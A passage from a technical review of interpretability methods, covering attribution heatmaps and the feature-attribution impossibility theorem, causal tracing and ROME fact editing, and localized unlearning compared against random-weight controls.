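The experimenters in these tests knew which cue to look for, but an inspector usually does not and may have no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this case by comparing the maps of normal networks and networks that relied on the cue, using images without the cue. They found that the methods gave no conclusive sign of the reliance. The blurred background was hard to detect even when it was present and known. In that condition, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21 on the hand X-rays.

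They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training examples, TCAV results, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images.

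Participants who saw no explanation gave a classifier that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not they had been warned about possible cues. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. The SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious, since unwarned participants who saw them for a normal model gave that model a 4. But the study had no group that saw meaningless heatmaps, which might have made people cautious too.

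Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measure. In a toy test with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure meant to show that a method finds a known cue. A high score is therefore weak evidence without the score for random maps to compare it with. The objection applies less to the table's comparison between reliant and normal networks, because both columns use the same measure and the same kind of map.

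Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on a cue and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using heatmaps from 70 networks in each. They tested it on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. With integrated gradients, it reached 72 to 83 per cent on one collection of shapes and 99 to 100 per cent on another. On the second collection, it succeeded even with images from unrelated classes that did not contain the cue, where a person would see nothing odd.

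So the maps can contain information about an unseen cue that people fail to notice. But an inspector would struggle to use that information, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known. Anyone able to build such a collection could test for the cue directly.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that interpreting the scores better cannot fix some of these failures. The theorem covers every method that has two particular properties.

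Completeness has already come up as a property of integrated gradients. For a model f, an input x with p features and a reference input X, which may be fixed or drawn from a distribution, it requires that

Φ₁ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where Φⱼ is the score of feature j and E[f(X)] is the average output on the reference inputs. Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). The score of feature j must then be the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

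Two models with a single input show the difficulty. Let the reference input be 0 and the actual input 1, and let

f(z) = z and g(z) = 3z − 2z².

Both models give 0 at the reference input and 1 at the actual input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for both models. But the slope of f is +1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 3 − 4z, which is −1 at z = 1. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. Someone who reads the positive score as "more of this feature raises the output" is therefore right about f but wrong about g. The score for g is positive because it reflects the total change in output between 0 and 1, including the steep rise at the start.

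The general result concerns any test that looks only at the scores and reports whether the model has some behaviour near x, such as reacting to small changes in feature j. Sensitivity is the probability that the test reports the behaviour when the model has it. Specificity is the probability that it reports none when the model lacks it. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class considered. For complete and linear methods, the theorem states that

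specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof uses two models that differ near x but receive the same score. Let x = 1 and the reference input be 0 again, and suppose the inspector cares about inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. The first model is 0 everywhere. The second equals z − 1 in that range, so its output changes whenever the input does. Its shape outside the range can be chosen freely, so let it follow a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to −0.1 at z = 0.9, where the two parts meet. Both models give 0 at the reference input and at x, so both get a score of 0.

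The same construction can give any two local behaviours the same score. Linearity reduces the many-feature case to a single feature. By completeness, that feature's score depends on the average output at the reference inputs, and changing the slope outside the range moves this average to any value without affecting the behaviour inside. If the test reports a reaction with probability t when given the shared score, it does so for both models, so its sensitivity is at most t and its specificity is at most 1 − t.

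### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires a class of models rich enough to contain these constructions, and at least some reference inputs outside the range of interest. Networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and the usual attribution methods give the right answer for them. The theorem also describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like the ones constructed.

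Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than that. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time under their choice of reference inputs. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether scores revealed which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on the three image datasets. The image results may not apply to watermarks, because the tests changed one pixel at a time and a watermark covers many pixels that the network may use together.

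Plain gradients are not complete, and the theorem does not apply to them if the range is small enough. In the example above, they give +1 for f and −1 for g. But removing a watermark is a large change, and a gradient can miss its effect.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) respond in *VARSHAP* by changing what the scores add up to. Their method adds random noise to the actual input and scores a feature by how much the output's variance falls when that feature is held fixed, so the model's behavior far from that input has almost no influence. For f and g at z = 1, with noise of small variance σ², the output variances are σ² and σ² + 8σ⁴. Both models again get nearly the same score, but this time it correctly indicates that they react to the input. The score does not show the direction of the reaction, but that matters less to an inspector who only wants to know whether a cue has any effect.

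Another reply is that complete scores account for the change in the model's output between the reference input and the actual one, which is not what the theorem addresses. If the reference is the same X-ray with the timestamp removed, the scores of the timestamp's pixels add up to exactly the effect of removing it. But the inspector must already know about the timestamp to choose that reference, and could get the same total by running the model on both images and subtracting the outputs.

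### What an inspector can use

The most dependable test of a suspected cue is to query the model directly, adding the cue to images that lack it, removing it from images that have it, and recording how often the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used such a test to establish which of their networks relied on the cue. Because any added object may change a network's answer, a matched control would add an irrelevant mark of the same size and contrast in the same place.

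For a feature with many possible values, the inspector can try values at random. If the effect shows up on a fraction q of the range, the inspector will find it in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, 22 tries give a 90 per cent chance. The number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that must change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels, under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 model runs give over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. That many runs is practical for checking one suspected watermark, but not for searching every group of pixels in an image.

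Heatmaps can narrow the search for a spurious cue by suggesting what to test. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts the maps of a whole dataset into recurring spatial patterns and then intervenes on them, for example by masking part of the input. The intervention is essential because heatmaps so readily mark conspicuous objects. Looking for patterns across many images may also help detect cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on brain scans, which compared attribution maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race. The comparison indicated that the disease classifiers were using demographic information, although no single map showed a recognizable cue.

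Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any method on networks trained to use a known cue before relying on it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest including networks that have seen the cue but have no reason to use it, since only these reveal false alarms. The test should use the same settings as the real inspection. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that scores have meaning only relative to choices such as the reference input and the way of perturbing features, so a test with one reference input is weak evidence of how an inspection with another will perform.

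A finding about one network may not hold for the next version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the feature ranked first by SHAP in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. When two features are strongly correlated, a model can predict equally well from either, and which one it learns to use may depend on chance. An inspector who finds that a network does not rely on a hospital tag therefore has to repeat the test after each retraining.

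## Editing a fact where causal tracing says it is stored

A developer who wants to correct a false fact in a language model has to decide which weights to change. This requires scores for the model's internal parts, whereas heatmaps score its inputs. The usual way to get these scores is causal tracing, a patching method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It gives high scores to a band of middle layers, and edits there work well, but edits in many other layers work too.

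### Tracing one fact

Each layer of a transformer, the standard kind of language model, has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to each token's hidden state, a running sum of activations that the next layer takes as input.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should end in "Seattle". Causal tracing has four steps:

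1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the initial activations of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. Run the noisy version once more, but overwrite a single hidden state with its saved value. Let the later layers continue from there and record the probability of "Seattle".
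4. Repeat step 3 for every token and every layer.

For this prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect of that state would be 0.499, or 54 per cent of the probability lost to the noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle") in the middle layers, where one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. To separate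 the effects of MLPs and attention, they restored the output of one or the other over several neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

They inferred from this that the middle MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

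### Rewriting the fact

To test the idea, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value v, which holds what the model knows about it: Wk = v. An edit has three stages:

1. Find the key by running the model on short texts that end with the subject and averaging the MLP's internal activations at the last token.
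2. Find a new value v* by gradient descent. It should make the model answer "Paris", say, without changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that the old key produces the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer usually receives. It steers the change away from directions that other facts use heavily.

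As a toy example, suppose C is the identity matrix and W maps the key (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) to (0, 3). The edit should make (1, 0) map to (5, 1). The formula adds (3, 1) to the first column of W, so (1, 0) now maps to (5, 1) and (0, 1) still maps to (0, 3). A key that partly overlaps with the edited one, such as (0.6, 0.8), receives 60 per cent of the change, so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

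ROME worked very well on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the original answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

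Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took the match with causal tracing as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they had compared the average trace with the average success of edits, and both averages could peak in the middle layers without being related.

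### Comparing the trace with the edit, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues traced each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Many of the traces peaked outside the layers that editing methods normally change, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing shows where to edit, those facts should be harder to rewrite in the usual layers.

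They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (the correlation was −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

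They also fitted regressions to the rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

Much of the variance behind that 94.7 per cent is probably just the difference between the last layer and the rest, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested. This left little for tracing to explain. On other measures, the layer left more variance unexplained, but tracing did hardly better. For reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3 per cent. The gain is statistically significant, but with more than 5,000 edits even a tiny effect would be.

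The result held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset (ZSRE, a set of questions), and for a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, the cases where a precise location should have mattered most.

### The version of the problem where tracing helped

Causal tracing looks for the true answer, so inserting a false one may be the wrong task for it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each with four editors: ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or of five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest additional share of variance in rewrite scores that tracing explained for any of the four editors.

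| Problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2% |

Fact forcing copies the conditions of causal tracing almost exactly, with the same noisy input and the same target. Tracing helped there, but only with fine-tuning. It raised the explained variance from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent for fine-tuning five layers, and by 0.3 points for ROME. Nobody needs to edit a model for noisy subjects, and even for this task Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

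The fact erasure row matters most for safety, since erasing a fact resembles removing dangerous or private information. Tracing added almost nothing there, even though knowing where a fact is stored should help to delete it.

### Attention heads chosen for truthfulness

The same problem arises with behaviours, and with other ways of locating them. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined inference-time intervention, a well-known method for making a model more truthful. For each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. They selected the 16 heads with the best classifiers. The intervention shifts each selected head's activations along the difference between their means for true and false answers.

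As a control, the researchers drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and intervened on them in the same way, at various strengths. The selected heads did much better on a combined score for truthful and informative answers, with a reported p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Ranking one selected set against 16 random ones cannot give a p-value below 1/17, so the reported figure depends on stronger assumptions. Many developers would have stopped here and concluded that truthfulness is located in those heads.

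Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the direction of the push. A head whose activations separate true from false poorly also gives a noisy direction, so the random heads received worse edits. To correct for this, they searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained a small adjustment to the heads' output on pairs of true and false answers, with a method normally used to fine-tune whole models.

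With optimized edits, changing the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, and changing the same random heads that had failed before often did too. A random control can therefore mislead even when it matches the selected components in number and type, if the intervention suits the selected components better than the random ones.

Sixteen heads may give enough freedom to produce any behaviour. Wang and Veitch repeated the search on 24 single heads drawn at random, and five of them matched full fine-tuning. The other 19 fell short, so heads are not interchangeable, but truthfulness classifiers did not identify the ones that worked, since none of the five had a good classifier.

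The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. These heads may therefore have some connection with what the model represents as true. The study tested only one behaviour in one fairly old model, so it does not show that every behaviour can be changed by editing random places in a model.

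### "An edit here works, so the fact is stored here"

Both studies show that successfully editing a fact or behaviour at a location identified by a method does not establish that the model stores the fact there.

The conclusion follows only if the edit would probably have failed elsewhere. Suppose ROME succeeds 99 per cent of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96 per cent of the time at one that does not. If a layer initially seemed equally likely to store the fact or not, a successful edit there should raise the probability that it does from 50 to 50.8 per cent. Edits to single heads succeed less often, so a success is more informative. But if five in 24 is typical, around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass the test, and a success at one of them cannot show that it is the right one.

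Edits succeed in so many layers partly because each layer of a transformer adds to the same running sum. An edit in one layer can therefore overwrite what earlier layers added or outweigh what later layers add. Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME does this, and that many layers could store a fact although only some do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that a rank-one weight edit is approximately equivalent to changing activations along a single direction. Such directions probably exist in any MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging the relevant information. An edit could then succeed in those layers whether or not they recall the fact.

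A stronger test would compare the location causal tracing identifies with others of the same kind, using the best available edit at each. Even if edits at the identified location clearly worked best, that would show only that it is a good place to edit. To establish where a fact is stored, experimenters need a model in which they put the fact in a known place, as some unlearning experiments do.

### What tracing may still get right

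Causal tracing may still be right about how information flows, and Hase and colleagues defend it on this point. It measures which hidden states carry the fact while the model answers. As noted earlier for unlearning, those states need not be the best place to intervene.

Tracing also led to one useful choice by drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues add that nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts.

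*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides newer evidence for both halves of the defence. Park and Jo studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They compared tracing with a gradient method and with a knockout test that sets MLP outputs to zero. All three methods ranked the layers very similarly, and tracing's rank correlations with the other two were 0.90 to 0.98. The knockout test is the most persuasive because it shows that the model needs these layers to give the right answer.

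They then edited facts at every position of a four-layer window and compared the success rates with the traces. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. An average trace can therefore predict editing success very well in one model and poorly in another, and a developer cannot tell which without trying the edits.

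But under this defence, a successful edit no longer counts as evidence that the trace was right, because tracing and editing test different things. Meng and colleagues used ROME mainly to provide that evidence.

### How editors choose layers now

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) describes causal tracing as still the standard way to choose which layer to edit. Many developers rely on tracing indirectly, by using layers that others chose with it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements using ROME at the default layer of a popular software toolkit, without running tracing itself.

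Other researchers have moved to measuring directly where edits work. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, a 2024 study of a different architecture, cited Hase and colleagues as a reason to test this. Park and Jo choose their layers by trying every four-layer window on 500 separate facts. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) also chooses where to edit by comparing positions empirically, and its editor handles 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

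Some recent editing methods that have their own way of selecting where to edit also report a random control. *HiEdit* (2026) learns which layers to edit for each fact and compares its choice with random layers. Editing random layers did worse, particularly at leaving other facts unchanged, but still inserted about 81 per cent of the new facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports that random neurons gave weaker edits, to varying degrees.

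*ACE* (2025) supports its choice differently, by leaving out the layers it identified as most important. Performance fell by 16.51 per cent without three layers of one type and by 40.45 per cent without two of another. But the editor also changed fewer layers in these tests, so they are not a matched control. Leaving out random layers instead would have shown how much of the drop came from editing fewer layers.

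*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the layers chosen by causal tracing with always editing the last three layers, which requires no localization. On Gemma 3, edits succeeded in 95.22 per cent of cases with tracing and 94.77 per cent with the fixed rule. Tracing scored higher on one of the harder tests of generalization, 75.01 to 70.90.

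Datta and colleagues directly compared traced layers with random ones, using a variant of ROME on ZSRE questions in three models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after editing. The last column is for their own method, which scores each layer by how closely its gradients for the old and new answers align.

| Model and prompt | Traced layer | Random layers (mean of three) | Gradient-chosen layer |
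|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, original wording | 96.7 | 85.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, reworded | 74.7 | 59.2 | 81.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, original wording | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, reworded | 88.6 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, original wording | 85.8 | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, reworded | 70.4 | 76.9 | 88.0 |

Tracing beats the random average in five of the six rows. This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether editing at the layer traced for a particular fact works better than editing at a fixed layer. A fixed layer chosen from the average trace can still be better than a random one. But the comparison uses only three random layers. Even if the traced layer had beaten all three, the p-value would be 1/4, and we can't tell from the average whether it did.

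The gradient method's results suggest that attribution can help choose which layer to edit when the score accounts for the new answer as well as recall of the old one. But on Gemma, editing at the gradient-chosen layer preserved only 77.4 per cent of unrelated answers, compared with 94.2 per cent at the traced layer.

Choosing a layer by testing edits is a stronger baseline for tracing than choosing one at random. On a set of biographical facts, Datta and colleagues tested every layer on a tenth of the data and used the best one for the rest. Edits at that layer reached an accuracy of 82.6 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 98.4 in LLaMA2-7B and 85.2 in Gemma3-12B, compared with 68.9, 88.2 and 68.2 at the traced layer. Tracing does not necessarily save computing time either, since on these long texts it took about as much in GPT-2 XL as testing every layer.

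## Unlearning at attributed weights and at random weights

Unlearning is more demanding than editing a single fact, because the developer wants the model to lose a whole body of information (the forget set) and to keep everything else (represented in training by the retain set). Developers usually do this by further training, with an objective that penalizes the model for reproducing the forget set. Such training tends to damage other knowledge as well. Localized unlearning tries to limit the damage:

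1. Score every weight, or small group of weights, by its importance to the forget set.
2. Select the top-scoring share, for example 10 per cent, and freeze the rest.
3. Train on the unlearning objective, changing only the selected weights.

Each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − η(m × g), where g is the gradient of the objective, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for a frozen one. The random control uses a different m with the same number of ones.

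*WAGLE* (2024) introduced a scoring method that several later studies have tested. The score of a weight θⱼ is

θⱼfⱼ − fⱼrⱼ/γ,

where fⱼ and rⱼ are the weight's gradients on the forget set and the retain set, and γ is a constant. The first term is the counterpart, for weights, of input times gradient. The second is a correction for interference with retained knowledge. If a weight is 0.5 and its forget gradient is 2, the first term is 1. With a retain gradient of 1 and γ = 4, the second term takes away 0.5.

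The original experiments included a random control, averaged over three trials. One objective, gradient difference, raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. With this objective, the average forgetting score was 0.535 for the attributed weights, 0.495 for random weights and 0.516 when all weights could change. Utility hardly differed. The attributed weights' lead over random weights came entirely from one of the four measures in the average, on which they scored 0.527 and random weights scored 0.321. On the other three, random weights did as well or slightly better.

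Selecting the largest weights instead gave a forgetting score of only 0.249 but raised utility from about 0.81 to 0.90. One pair of scores is not enough to tell whether large weights are a poor choice or the training only stopped at an earlier point on the same trade-off between forgetting and utility.

### Three methods against random selection

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared whole trade-off curves. They tried to make two models, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

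Their unit of selection was the value vector. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ,

where the value vectors v are fixed after training and the coefficients m depend on the input. The researchers scored all the value vectors with three methods and unfroze the top 10 per cent. The method they call Activations multiplies the size of a vector's coefficient by the vector's length. MemFlex selects vectors that have a large gradient on the forget set, unless their gradient on the retain set points in nearly the same direction. For WAGLE, they averaged the scores of the weights in each vector.

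They measured how much a model retained by its extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it can complete a ten-token answer after the first three tokens, its extraction strength is 0.7. Good unlearning makes extraction strength low on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. They then mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and plotted retention against forgetting. Their main score is the area under this curve. A second score is TOFU's own measure of forgetting, taken at the point where the model has lost 5 per cent of its utility. Higher is better for both.

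| Selection | Llama, area | Llama, forgetting at 95% utility | OLMo2, area | OLMo2, forgetting at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (mean of three) | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection came first in every column. On Llama, its lead over WAGLE in area score is smaller than the standard deviation between random draws (0.005). On OLMo2, its smallest lead in area is 0.040 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead, even with only three draws.

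The conditions also differed in learning rate, which was 6 × 10⁻⁵ for random selection and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Activations and WAGLE. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate so that each run came close to complete forgetting without ruining the model. This is a reasonable way to match the conditions for measuring how much damage a given amount of forgetting causes. Smaller steps were enough for the attributed vectors, which suggests that these vectors did strongly influence the forgotten answers. They probably strongly influenced the retained answers too.

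In three further tests on Llama, WAGLE sometimes had a tiny advantage in area. With 5 per cent of the vectors, it scored 0.526 against 0.521 for random selection, but it was clearly worse at the 95 per cent utility point (−16.82 against −14.34). A different unlearning objective gave a similar pattern. Because WAGLE was designed for individual weights, Lee and colleagues also repeated the comparison on individual weights, updating 80 per cent of them. The areas were close, at 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for random selection, as one would expect when a random 80 per cent contains about four-fifths of the attributed weights. Random selection again did better at the utility point.

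### Giving the method the true location

These results could mean that the methods fail to find the right weights, or that there are no uniquely right weights to find. Lee and colleagues separated the two explanations with an oracle:

1. Train a model on the retain set only. This is the ideal outcome of unlearning, a model that never saw the forget set.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and train on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
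3. Unlearn the forget set twice, starting from the model in step 2. The oracle run may change only the vectors chosen in step 2. The random run may change only an equal number of other vectors.

If location matters, the oracle should easily perform best, since its vectors are the only ones that changed when the model learned the forget set. The researchers tried four objectives. WGA lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, with more weight on tokens the model predicts confidently. NPO uses the answers as examples of what to avoid, and DPO also trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction. The table gives the average area over five random seeds.

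| Objective | Llama, random | Llama, oracle | OLMo2, random | OLMo2, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle did better than random selection in four of the eight comparisons on the first score and five of the eight on the second. None of the 16 differences had a p-value below 0.3. The result was similar on LUME, a set of synthetic personal records, where the areas were 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random selection.

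These objectives depend only on the model's final output, so they may not make good use of the right vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the output of every MLP layer to match the corresponding output in the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. The random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the oracle's vectors could.

The formula for an MLP layer suggests how this is possible. Suppose learning the forget set added (3, 0) to v₁, and a question about a forgotten author gives the coefficients m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 1. The unwanted contribution is (6, 0). The oracle can subtract (3, 0) from v₁. The random run can leave v₁ alone and subtract (6, 0) from v₂, which gives the same output for this question. The output for a retained question with m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1 would be wrong by (−6, 0). But real layers have thousands of value vectors, and training may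 find a combination of small changes that nearly cancel on the retained questions.

### What five seeds can show

The published p-values are weak evidence that location makes no difference. To test a difference in area, Lee and colleagues randomly swapped matching points between the two curves and recalculated the areas. But all 21 points on a curve are mixtures of the same two models, so the test gives little information about how the result would vary with other choices of vectors. Comparing the seeds directly would be better, but there are only five pairs. Even if the oracle did better in all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 2/2⁵, about 0.06.

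In all eight comparisons, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval puts the oracle's advantage in area below about 0.035. These intervals are calculated from the published averages and spreads, and assume that the differences are normally distributed. The average difference across the eight comparisons is practically zero. For comparison, random selection led the three attribution methods on OLMo2 by 0.040 to 0.074. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from knowing the location, on this measure, but it can't rule out a benefit of 0.01 or 0.02.

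The second score is less certain. With NPO on Llama, the oracle's average lead over random selection was 0.89 and the average absolute difference was 0.90, so the oracle must have been ahead on practically every seed. A paired t-test on the seeds would give a p-value of about 0.04, but the published p-value is 0.31. Chance would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons, and random selection did slightly better with the same objective on OLMo2.

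Confining the forget set to a tenth of the value vectors is also artificial, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary training can change every weight. They looked only at MLP layers and did not test whether the forgotten information could come back. In the example with two vectors, the random run hides what v₁ learned without removing it. If later training restored v₂, the information would return.

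### Rephrased questions and relearning

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested recovery and reached a more favourable view of localization. It divides the recall of a fact into two stages. Early MLP layers look up what the model knows about the subject, and later components extract and output the answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which score components by their effect on the final output, tend to select the later stage. Changing that stage may stop the model from answering when the question is asked one way, but leave the fact in the model.

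To find the fact-lookup layers for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations after each layer and looked for the layers where its accuracy rose quickly. In Gemma-7B these were layers 2 to 7. For other facts, they used a form of patching that measures how much an MLP contributes through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the selected layers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned weights selected by causal tracing, weights selected by attribution patching (a faster approximation based on gradients), random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. All the selections except the last two had the same number of weights.

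In one experiment, researchers edited three models to change the sport associated with 16 or 64 athletes. The different selections of weights worked about equally well when the prompts kept their original wording. With multiple-choice questions, edits to the fact-lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63 per cent of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20 per cent after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

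The difference between 63 and 20 per cent comes from comparing the fact-lookup layers with causal tracing, though. Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model as competitive on the same relearning test. The result is therefore good evidence that causal tracing was a bad choice here, perhaps worse than random, but weak evidence that the fact-lookup layers resist relearning better than random ones. On a second dataset, CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7 per cent of the facts for any selection, so the test could hardly distinguish between selections.

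The evidence from multiple-choice questions is stronger, because fact lookup beat every other selection there, including random MLP layers trained with the same settings. Its advantage was largest on CounterFact. Random components did better in only one test with reworded prompts.

Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the models' knowledge of which sport every basketball player plays. The table shows how often each model still gave the correct answer.

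| Selection | Original wording (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | Other athletes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 |

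The model with random components had forgotten almost nothing even in the original wording, so fact lookup's win over it is not decisive. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, but gave the random components the rate that suited causal tracing. The control therefore matches the number of weights but not the strength of unlearning. All MLP layers and the whole model are fairer comparisons, and fact lookup's gain over them on multiple-choice questions is 9 to 17 points.

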